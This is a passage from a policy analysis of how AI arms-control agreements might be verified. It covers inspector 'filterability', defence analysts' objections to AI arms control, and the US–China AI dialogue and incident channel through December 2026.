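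Daley would therefore require inspectors to prove what they had collected and kept, and to promise to ignore the rest. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a state.

The reply is most convincing for simple questions asked rarely. A yearly yes or no on whether a country's developers had stayed under a limit would reveal much less than the fortnightly breakdown that VCAD might provide. But a developer could train and use a new model long before the yearly answer arrived. Both governments would also have to trust the system that produced the answer. China would hardly accept a code reviewer that ran on an American model, and the US would have the same objection to a Chinese one. As Scher notes, inspectors would also need to know that the reviewer had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

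None of this helps if one side does not want a deal. Daley observes that if a large lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to give its rival even a warning. Some American defence analysts go further and oppose AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that states invest heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general capability and the real contest is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

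MIRI's draft treaty partly answers this objection, because chips are among those inputs and inspectors can count them. But a country that limited its chips would be limiting much of its computing industry, not just a class of weapons. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to think governments would refuse such a treaty than to think inspectors could not verify it.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

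The US and Chinese governments are discussing less ambitious measures on AI. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they formally established it, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which say the purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November.

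The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the US and China to use their dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* also expected talks about risk and rules for reporting incidents. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

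When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

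The dialogue's published aims do not include reports on AI spending or compute. Officials could add them later or may have raised them in private, but there is no public sign of either. The November chip restrictions, which China opposed, also make an early exchange of compute figures less likely, because the US could use those figures to judge how well its restrictions were working.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. An exchange of compute or spending figures would need similar rules, and the US has made little progress toward them. On 3 December, officials met the six American companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI controls with the Trump administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the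 companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. The announced terms do not mention research budgets.
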